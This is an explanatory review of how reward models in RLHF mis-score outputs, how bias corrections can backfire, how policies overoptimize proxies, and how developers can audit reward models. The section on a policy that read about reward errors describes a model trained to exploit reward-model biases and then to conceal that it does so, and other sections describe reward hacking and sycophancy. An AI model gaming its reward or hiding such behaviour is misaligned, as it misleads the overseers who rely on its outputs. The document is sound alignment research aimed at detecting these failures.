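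A regression on both features would have avoided the mistake, because it gives length a weight of 0 and confidence a weight of 1 on either set of responses. But researchers can include only the features they have thought to measure.

Correlations between features differ across models. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that endorsed the author's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and post. In unadjusted averages, however, endorsing responses were shorter for only six of the eight models.

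A reward's correlation with a feature can also differ between a preference dataset and the outputs of the policy trained on it. Ryan Park and colleagues found this in 2024 for DPO, where the change in a response's probability during training implies a reward for that response. The implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy.

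### Reliance as a property of the test responses

Lamparth and colleagues give the regression weights a formal definition. For a list of measured features $\Phi$ and a distribution $D$ of prompts and responses, the linear reliance of a reward model $r$ is

$$g(r;D)=\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\Phi\,r].$$

The result can depend on $D$, as in the formula for accuracy. If the score is exactly a weighted sum of the measured features, $g$ returns the same weights on every distribution. The weights can change if the score depends on an unmeasured feature, as in the worked case, or depends nonlinearly on a measured one.

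Their example of the nonlinear case adds the square of a feature to the score. On test responses where the feature averages zero, its weight is 1.0. On responses where it averages 1.5 standard deviations lower, the weight is −1.4, so the same reward model appears to reward the feature on one test set and penalize it on the other. A correction based on the first weight lowers the policy's true quality, while one based on the second raises the same policy's true quality.

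The standard correction for feature $i$ is

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i(r;D)\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

On $D$, this sets the weight of feature $i$ to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The correction therefore always passes a check on $D$, whatever happens in training.

Lamparth and colleagues classify what happens in training by comparing two policies that maximize the KL-penalized objective, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. They ask whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to expected true quality on the test distribution, given the prompt and the other features.

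| True quality after the correction | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can occur when the targeted feature carries real information. Yuyan Bu and colleagues reported in 2025 that two ways of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when a correction's outcome depends on which test responses the developer used to calculate it, as in the squared-feature example.

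### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 3.9 concerns what a developer can learn from test responses alone. The proof uses three features that are uncorrelated in the test responses and can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, true quality depends only on the quality feature, and the correction removes length. Lamparth and colleagues construct four initial policies whose outputs differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The results below use $\beta=1$ and set to 0.1 a small positive correlation that the proof leaves unspecified.

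| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in average confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test responses are the same in every row, so any statistic calculated from them is the same too, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response.

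The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all initial policies. It requires only that four particular policies exist, so it doesn't show how often a correction that looks good on a benchmark fails in training. In the proof, these policies' outputs have correlations of up to 0.5 between features that are uncorrelated in the test responses. If the correlations in real policies' outputs were usually close to those in benchmark responses, benchmark diagnoses would usually be right. The Reddit responses suggest that some correlations even change sign between models, but this evidence covers only one pair of features.

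The proof's case of harmful substitution is also odd, because average confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the policy exploits confidence less with the correction than without it. It still counts as substitution because the definition covers any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. The theorem still holds, since reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence turns the fall into a rise. But a case can be labeled harmful substitution even when the policy hasn't found anything new to exploit.

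Lamparth and colleagues see their theorem as consistent with Malik and colleagues' lineage finding. However, the theorem fixes the reward model and varies the initial policy, while Malik and colleagues' runs did the reverse. Shang and colleagues' experiment with the InternLM2 reward model is a closer match, since the same reward model improved two policies and harmed two others, but it involved no correction.

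The proof also requires test responses that differ from the initial policy's outputs. If the developer samples the test responses from the initial policy and knows $\beta$, they can estimate what the trained policy will produce by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The same calculation with $r'$ predicts the effect of the correction. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when training favors responses that the initial policy rarely writes, since the sample may contain none of them.

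A developer can identify the outcome by also examining the outputs of both trained policies (Theorem 3.10). The developer needs the changes in true quality and in the average of every other spurious feature. These quantities define the outcomes, so the theorem nearly restates the definitions. The proof mainly confirms that the quantities are averages over the two policies' outputs.

The theorem is still useful as a list of what a developer has to measure, which includes true quality and every spurious feature that might change. Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues set a noise threshold for each feature and count any change above its threshold as redirection. With ten independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a correction that affects none of them would appear to cause redirection about 40% of the time. The researchers accept the extra false alarms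 to miss fewer real cases.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in actual training runs. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a policy gradient method similar to RLOO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the score and ran each version four times for 600 steps.

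| Measure | Initial policy | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The policy's stated confidence, which is the probability it gives when asked that its answer is correct, also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 without a penalty to 0.65 with the larger penalty.

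A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The runs without a penalty kept the initial policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for accuracy at the larger penalty. The effects of the smaller penalty are borderline detectable with four runs.

The evidence that the policy exploited confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but lower accuracy accounts for about four fifths of that growth. The policy also stated its confidence on trivia questions, whereas the reward model had scored ordinary answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the scores of those answers depended more on confidence under the length penalty. They infer this from earlier findings that reward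 models favor confident answers and from the fact that hedging makes answers longer. The penalty might also lower accuracy independently of the reward model. Training with the penalty but without the reward model's score would help separate these explanations.

In 2025, Yuchun Miao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in PPO with three other policies and another reward model, and found a different side effect. Quality still declined late in training, but the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. Their evidence is qualitative, and they didn't compare refusals with those of the unpenalized policy. If the result holds up, a length penalty can lead to overconfidence in one setup and excessive caution in another, so knowing which feature was penalized isn't enough to predict which fault will follow.

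### A length correction that failed within prompts

In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve relating scores to response length across all prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Lamparth's team applied it to five reward models, using responses from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Each reward model then chose among 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts.

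The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured across all prompts. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table also includes the linear probe for length. The length-adjusted win rates compare the chosen responses with those that the uncorrected reward model chose.

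| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After Huang's correction | After the probe | Win rate, Huang's correction | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
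| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The correction can introduce a length bias where there was none. Suppose some prompts get answers of about 100 tokens with an average score of 2, and others get answers of about 300 tokens with an average score of 4, but length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same prompt. Across all prompts, the score rises by one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that slope penalizes longer answers to the same prompt by one point per 100 tokens.

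All the responses in this experiment came from the same policy whose outputs the reward models had to choose between, so the source of the test responses can't explain the failure. Even an audit that samples from the right policy can attribute errors to the wrong feature if it pools responses that are never compared during selection.

Win rates dropped only slightly, to at most 1.8 points below even. The largest loss from Huang's correction was on school math problems, where accuracy with Malik and colleagues' reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other features, so they can't tell whether these failures are overcorrection or substitution.

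The probe improved results with four of the five reward models. With the fifth, it produced the worst win rate in the table, even though it had almost eliminated that model's within-prompt correlation with length. The direction it removed may also have carried information about quality. The comparison may favor the probe, because Fein, Lamparth and others developed it. They used Huang's correction at its default strength of 1, although the correction's developers had reported the best RewardBench results at about 1.4.

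Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-test. Another 12 report a gain in quality on a policy's outputs but don't report changes in a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 don't measure a change in true quality on a policy's outputs, and none of the 30 measures confidence on those outputs.

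In their survey, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that none of these works provides enough evidence to certify success. They reach this conclusion because measurements are missing, and most of the corrections may have worked. They add that harmful substitution remains possible for the 12 works with a reported gain. But their definition excludes harmful substitution when true quality improves, so such substitution could have occurred in one of these works only if its reported gain is wrong.

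### What rewriting a response settles

Features that occur together are hard to separate by observation, but a researcher can change one and score the response again. In the worked case, padding a response without changing its confidence would leave the score unchanged, while making it more confident at the same length would raise the score. The test would give the same result on benchmark responses and the policy's own, and it would have ruled out length as the cause before anyone subtracted points for long responses.

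Jixuan Leng and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025. They added numerical confidence statements to otherwise identical responses, and reward models gave higher scores to those that stated higher confidence. Since nothing else differed, the stated confidence must have caused the difference in score.

A change in score is an error only if true quality doesn't change in the same way. Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy therefore used both a reward model and a strong language model judge to assess rewritten responses of equal length. They tested the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used with GRPO. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored 10 that the judge disfavored, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words. They did not measure expressed confidence, so a developer could not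 have used their list to anticipate the fault that Lamparth and colleagues report.

Changing only one feature of a response is hard. Removing the hedges from an answer usually shortens it, and a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. If the score depends nonlinearly on a feature, the effect of a rewrite also varies with the starting point, so a test on benchmark responses may not carry over to the policy's. Suppressing a sparse autoencoder feature, as in *SteerRM*, changes the reward model instead of the response. It shows that the score depends on that internal feature, but the feature may represent more than its label suggests.

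*CriticHack* (2026) reports an intervention on a policy's own behavior in robots trained with a reward model that scores images. The reward model distinguished successes from failures, and training raised the success rate, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. Most of the initial policy's failures made little progress and scored low, while acting on the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher than competing attempts. The researchers rescored each attempt using images in which they had returned the objects not named in the instruction to their original places. Training on these scores removed the increase in wrong-object failures, which links the scoring error to the change in the policy. Rescoring without training on the new scores could not have established that link.

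Without such a training run, a rewrite test shows only what the reward model responds to. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy does not necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

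## Errors that appear during training

Researchers can learn which of a reward model's errors a policy picks up by saving the policy's outputs at several points in a training run, scoring them with the reward model, and comparing the scores with some form of ground truth. Some errors already appear in the scores of the initial policy's outputs. Others matter only later, after training has led the policy to often write a kind of output that it rarely or never wrote at the start.

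### Proxy and gold scores as the policy moves

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for such experiments in 2022. Developers have long since replaced the GPT-3 models they used, but later studies still follow their design. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxies of different sizes and recorded the proxy score and the gold score as KL divergence from the initial policy grew. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, they fitted the gold score with

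$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted the results at $n=60{,}000$. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

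Given the location of the peak, the formulas determine the rest of the curve. For example, if the gold score peaks at best-of-100, best-of-10 achieves 86% of the maximum gain, best-of-1,000 achieves 92%, and best-of-60,000 achieves 56%. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence in best-of-n and at 7.4 times in RL.

Gao and colleagues also published the scores for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Each row below gives the answer that a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest among $n$ samples.

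| $n$ | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

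The policy found the right answer, the sponge, within ten samples but lost it by the thirtieth because the proxy scored a worse answer higher. The gold score then recovered, but only because the gold model mistakenly scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions are much noisier than averages across questions.

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so it cannot reveal an error that only training would create. The fall in the gold score therefore comes entirely from rare outputs that the initial policy could already produce. The proxies were trained on pairs of the initial policy's own responses, so the fall doesn't depend on off-policy training data. The score probably fell because the training pairs contained very few responses as extreme as the best of a thousand.

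Independent noise alone cannot lower average quality, so Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but their curves are averages over all outputs and don't show which errors caused the reversal.

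The errors did not depend much on the size of the policy. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two sizes from one model family, so it is weak evidence about today's much larger policies.

### What later scaling studies changed

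Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained Qwen3 proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n, up to $n=8{,}192$. This peak score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

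The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling that divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000. The derivation assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a comparison provides no information about similar responses. Real reward models do generalize, which makes the theory's good fit somewhat surprising. Aouad and colleagues also tested a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalized training, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

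In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Gao's RL formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

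*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more data from the initial policy may not prevent the decline. The best-fitting reward model can depend on which policy wrote the responses people compared. Once the policy's outputs change, even unlimited data from the initial policy may not produce the reward model that best fits the new outputs. The paper corrects for this by reweighting the old comparisons, while most published pipelines that address the problem collect new ones.

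### Fresh comparisons in published pipelines

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much new comparisons could help. Suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than after a single run of length $d$. If the single run went far enough to lose its whole gain, splitting it into two rounds would bring the final score to 1.9 times the single run's peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

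Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the practice. Annotators compared responses from Meta's chat models in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons and totaled 1.4 million. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to V5, and gathered new comparisons with the latest models before each new round. It also built its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that they would contain the same knowledge as the policy and not reward invented facts.

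Meta says it collected the new batches because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses from an improved policy. It cites earlier work on other tasks for this claim and doesn't report the size of the drop. A figure would have been hard to interpret because the comparisons also became harder. As the policy improved, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly equal, and Meta asked them to write more complex prompts over time.

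Results from Meta's final reward model for helpfulness give an estimate of how near-ties affect average accuracy. The model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better, 67.5% where it was better, 60.9% where it was slightly better and 54.7% where the difference was negligible. Its average accuracy would be 66% on a batch with equal numbers of all four kinds, but 62% if their shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in that order, even with the same accuracy on each kind.

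Meta also looked for exploitation by scoring its policies with a second reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence between the two models' scores. Meta suggests that regularly updating its own reward model may have helped prevent divergence. However, the check would miss any error that both models share, and the effect of the updates is uncertain without a comparison run that kept the first reward model throughout. When Meta compared its policies with ChatGPT, the policies won by a wider margin under its own reward models than under GPT-4. That could be a sign of exploitation or simply a difference in how the judges rate responses.

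RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhymes, but the reward model was probably not the cause. Meta attributes the decline to forgetting, since it had trained V3 only on samples from V2, and adding the best samples from all earlier versions helped. A decline during training is therefore weak evidence of a reward model error until someone checks how the reward model scores the faulty outputs.

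Later developers have disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use alignment data, describes how Meta used its comparisons to train reward models but reports finding no related information in the follow-up work. Some researchers adapt the reward model instead of replacing it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) started with a reward model trained on other models' responses and continually adapted it to the current policy's responses during PPO. The policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model.

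### Robots that opened the wrong drawer

Unlike the language model pipelines, the robot experiments in *CriticHack* use a simulator that records which object the robot actually moved, which provides a reliable label for the kind of every failure. In the main task, the robot is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The researchers trained a policy with PPO against Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, and against another, RoboReward-8B. As a control, they used the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward.

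| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have approved both reward models. The reward caused the rise in wrong-drawer failures, since the control used the same initial policy, task and training method. On a physical robot, the same failure occurred in 24.2% of trials with the policies trained against Robometer and in 10.0% with those trained on task completion.

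Robometer's accuracy gave no warning either. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's attempts it was 0.850. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone it was only 0.539, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

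where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here $\lambda$ is about 0.17, and Robometer ranked successes above the remaining failures about 91% of the time. Even if it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Wrong-drawer failures became more frequent although Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Under a strong KL penalty, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score exceeds that of the outputs it competes with, and both outcomes exceeded it by nearly the same amount. Both therefore replaced low-scoring failures. The error was therefore present from the start, in one attempt out of seven, and the wrong-drawer failures became more frequent as KL divergence increased, at every checkpoint the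 researchers examined.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a similar decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube stood there. When the decoy stood in the second position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training eliminated wrong stacks. They had predicted both outcomes from the initial policy's attempts. The same reward model error was harmful in one arrangement and helpful in the other because of what else the policy was likely to do.

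The predictions were less accurate when training changed the whole policy. The researchers note that full fine-tuning also creates new behavior, so reweighting the initial policy's attempts gives only a first approximation. Their predictions were more accurate for a restricted policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. For that policy, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

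Much of this should carry over to language models. The weighted average holds for any mixture of failures, and a benchmark's overall accuracy can hide a weak category in the same way. The same formula also describes what grows under a KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues used it in 2026 to explain why RLHF makes language models more sycophantic, and confirmed the predicted direction with best-of-n sampling. In text, a close counterpart to opening the wrong drawer is a fluent answer to a slightly different question, which RewardBench 2 tests in its Focus domain.

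Robometer has trouble telling objects apart by position, a weakness specific to models that interpret images. The setting also made the error unusually easy to find. Each policy had a single narrow task, the failures fell into two kinds the researchers had defined in advance, and the harmful kind made up 14% of the initial attempts. A language model answers thousands of different prompts, and its harmful outputs may at first be too rare to appear in any sample. It is unknown how often language models meet the favorable conditions of the drawer task.

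### A policy that read about reward errors

All the policies discussed so far could exploit an error only after producing an output that the reward model overrated. A language model might also learn about such errors by reading. Anthropic researchers explored this possibility in an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

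The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for needless decimal places or for answers that end by recommending a film. They then sampled several answers to each prompt in a large set and used a language model to count how many of the biases each answer exploited. Next, they used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts. For five of the biases, they removed every training example in which an answer exploited the bias or could have done so.

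DPO made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often too. No reward signal had favored those behaviors, so the model must have connected them with the others through the documents. Further training taught it to conceal what it was doing, and it then almost never mentioned reward model biases under automated questioning. When the researchers trained only on high-scoring answers, without rejected ones, the tendency carried over less well to the held-out biases.

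This is a limiting case for predicting exploitation from a record of scored outputs. The trained policy exploited the held-out biases, even though a complete record of its training examples would have contained no instance of it doing so. In terms of Shang and colleagues' dynamics, the documents gave a shared feature to outputs that had nothing visible in common, and rewarding some of these outputs raised the probability of the rest.

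The setup was highly artificial. The documents presented the biases as established findings, the training scores came from a count of those biases instead of a reward model trained on preferences, and special instructions first elicited the behavior. The experiment shows that a policy can generalize from described errors to others it has read about, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training, where descriptions of reward model errors are a tiny part of the text a model reads and may not match the errors of the reward model in use.

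### Telling a new error from an old one

Most training records consist of two averages, the reward score and some estimate of true quality. The gap between them at step $t$ can be written as

$$\text{gap}_t=\sum_c p_t(c)\,e_t(c),$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the share of outputs of kind $c$ and $e_t(c)$ is the average amount by which the reward model overrates them. Suppose fabricated answers make up 5% of the initial policy's outputs, the reward model overrates them by 2 points, and it scores everything else correctly. The gap is 0.1. It grows to 1.0 if fabrications spread to 50% of the outputs. It also grows to 1.0 if fabrications stay at 5% and the policy begins to write some other overrated kind of answer, absent at first, in 45% of cases. The two curves can be identical, although a check of the initial policy's outputs would have revealed the cause of the first and missed the cause of the second.

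Separating the two cases requires labels that identify the kind of output at more than one checkpoint. Labels from only the end of training show what the policy does now, but not whether it did so before. Wang and colleagues tested their policies before and after training, so they could tell that the policies already left factual questions unanswered before training. The labels also have to cover the behavior that changes. Lamparth and colleagues noticed that their length-penalty runs lost trivia accuracy only because they tested for it.

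Even when outputs from the start of training are labeled, whether an error counts as new depends on the sample size. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so few errors are strictly new. Labels from intermediate checkpoints help because they show whether the error grew steadily from a low rate or appeared suddenly late in the run.

When problems have exact answers, it is practical to label every solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 solutions that their policy wrote in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the reward model's average error did not grow as the policy changed. The reward model still gave overestimates on hard problems, as described earlier, so a steady, slightly low average can hide errors in the other direction. An answer key also shows only whether a solution is right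 or wrong, not what kind of mistake it contains.

For runs without an answer key, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the score distribution, disagreement among checkers, and outputs with unusually high scores but weak independent support. These measures can show a developer when to look more closely. If the developer has also saved the outputs from each checkpoint, people can label the earlier ones after finding a fault to learn when it began.

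## Auditing a reward model on a policy's own outputs

A reward model's errors show up in training records only after the policy has learned from them. To find errors earlier, a developer can sample the policy before the main training run, score the samples with the reward model, and check the scores against human judgments or an answer key. A full audit covers outputs from the initial policy, from best-of-$n$ selection with increasing $n$, from the policy after a short training run, and from a second policy of a different lineage.

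### The initial policy's responses

The prompts should come from the training set, because Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on those prompts predicted training results better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the initial policy and scores them all. People then label two responses per prompt, one picked at random and the one with the highest score. The developer should pick the highest score within each prompt, not across all prompts, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

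The random responses show how often the policy meets each error. A benchmark can show that a reward model overrates fabricated answers, but it can't show whether a particular policy fabricates in 5% of its responses or 0.01%. The number of labels needed depends on how rare the fault is. If a type of output has frequency $p$, a sample of $m$ independent responses contains none of it with probability $(1-p)^m$, and

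$$(1-p)^m\approx e^{-pm}\le 0.05\quad\text{requires}\quad m\ge\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a given fault at least once, a developer needs about 300 samples if it appears in 1% of outputs and about 30,000 if it appears in 0.01%. Many responses to a few prompts don't count as independent samples. If only one prompt in a hundred provokes the fault, the developer needs about 300 different prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

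*RLAnything* (2026), which trains a policy and a reward model together, tests the reward model on the policy's own attempts. For each programming task, the policy writes 16 solutions and the reward model writes 32 unit tests. The researchers count how many tests accept all the correct solutions and reject all the wrong ones. A unit test that meets this standard for one policy may not meet it for another that makes different mistakes.

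### Selecting from more samples

The second set of labels is a best-of-n test, which the developer can repeat at larger $n$ to see what stronger selection favors. The table applies this test to policies A and B from the earlier example. Policy A fabricates in 5% of its responses and policy B in 0.01%, and both give good answers in 30%. The reward model scores fabrications 3 instead of 0, good answers 2 and mediocre ones 1. In every row, the developer labels one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

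| Labeled response | KL divergence, at most | Fabrications found, A | True quality, A | Fabrications found, B | True quality, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 185 | 1.45 | 0.4 | 1.76 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 560 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 1.99 |
| Best of 256 | 4.55 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 25 | 1.95 |

For policy A, selection helps at $n=4$ but does harm at $n=16$, even though the average reward score keeps rising. Policy B loses almost nothing even at $n=256$. A developer who tried only one value of $n$ could miss the point where selection starts to do harm.

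Selection also saves labels. Finding a fabrication from policy B with 95% probability takes about 120 labels with best-of-256, compared with 30,000 for random responses. The policy still has to generate about 30,000 responses, but sampling and scoring them is much cheaper than having people read them.

These savings depend on policy B fabricating equally often on every prompt and on fabrications getting the highest score. If all the fabrications came from 10 of the 1,000 prompts, at a rate of 1% on each, best-of-256 would find about 9 instead of 25. If the reward model scored fabrications 1.9, best-of-16 would keep one only when the 16 responses included no good answer, which happens on about 0.3% of prompts. Shang and colleagues showed that errors with middling scores can stall training, so auditors still need to label random responses.

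The KL values in the table follow Gao and colleagues' formula, which comes from the ranks of the responses. If all scores differ, the response that best-of-n keeps lies at a quantile $v$ of the policy's scores with density $nv^{n-1}$, whereas a random response has density 1. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\big(nv^{n-1}\big)\,dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

When a policy repeats itself, the divergence is smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that accounts for each response's probability. For example, if a policy has only four equally likely answers to a prompt, the divergence can't exceed $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, however large $n$ is. Sampling more responses from such a policy soon stops revealing anything new.

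Best-of-n also can't reproduce the large divergences a policy can reach later in training, because the required $n$ grows roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$. A KL divergence of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n can't reveal errors that spread between prompts during training, either.

### A short training run and a second policy

To find errors of that kind, the developer has to train the policy briefly against the reward model, sample new responses to the same prompts, and label them. Comparing random responses from before and after training shows which faults became more common. Benchmark pairs can't show this because they don't change with the policy. Detecting a rise in a fault's frequency from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 430 labels at each checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000, so only large changes are practical to detect.

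Control runs help show whether a reward error caused a rise in some feature of the policy's outputs, such as length. In the experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, the policy's average solution on a mathematics test grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. It grew to 1,049 tokens in the run that used the answer key as its reward, but only to 863 in the run with random rewards. The policy had apparently learned that longer reasoning helps. Without the answer-key run, a developer might have mistaken the growth for exploitation of a length bias and penalized longer solutions.

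A short run can also end too early for an audit to find much change. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy for 50 steps on hard problems only, its test accuracy went from 72.2% to just 72.3% in the first 25 steps, then rose to 74.1%.

In creative writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained a judge with four billion parameters on preference data, which raised its accuracy on pairs of human-written stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. They then trained one policy against the improved judge and another against the original. They rated both policies by Elo, a scale based on pairwise comparisons, using a larger judge as ground truth. The policy trained against the improved judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the other policy stood at 542. The improved judge would therefore have looked better in an audit near the peak, but worse than the original in an audit at step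 460.

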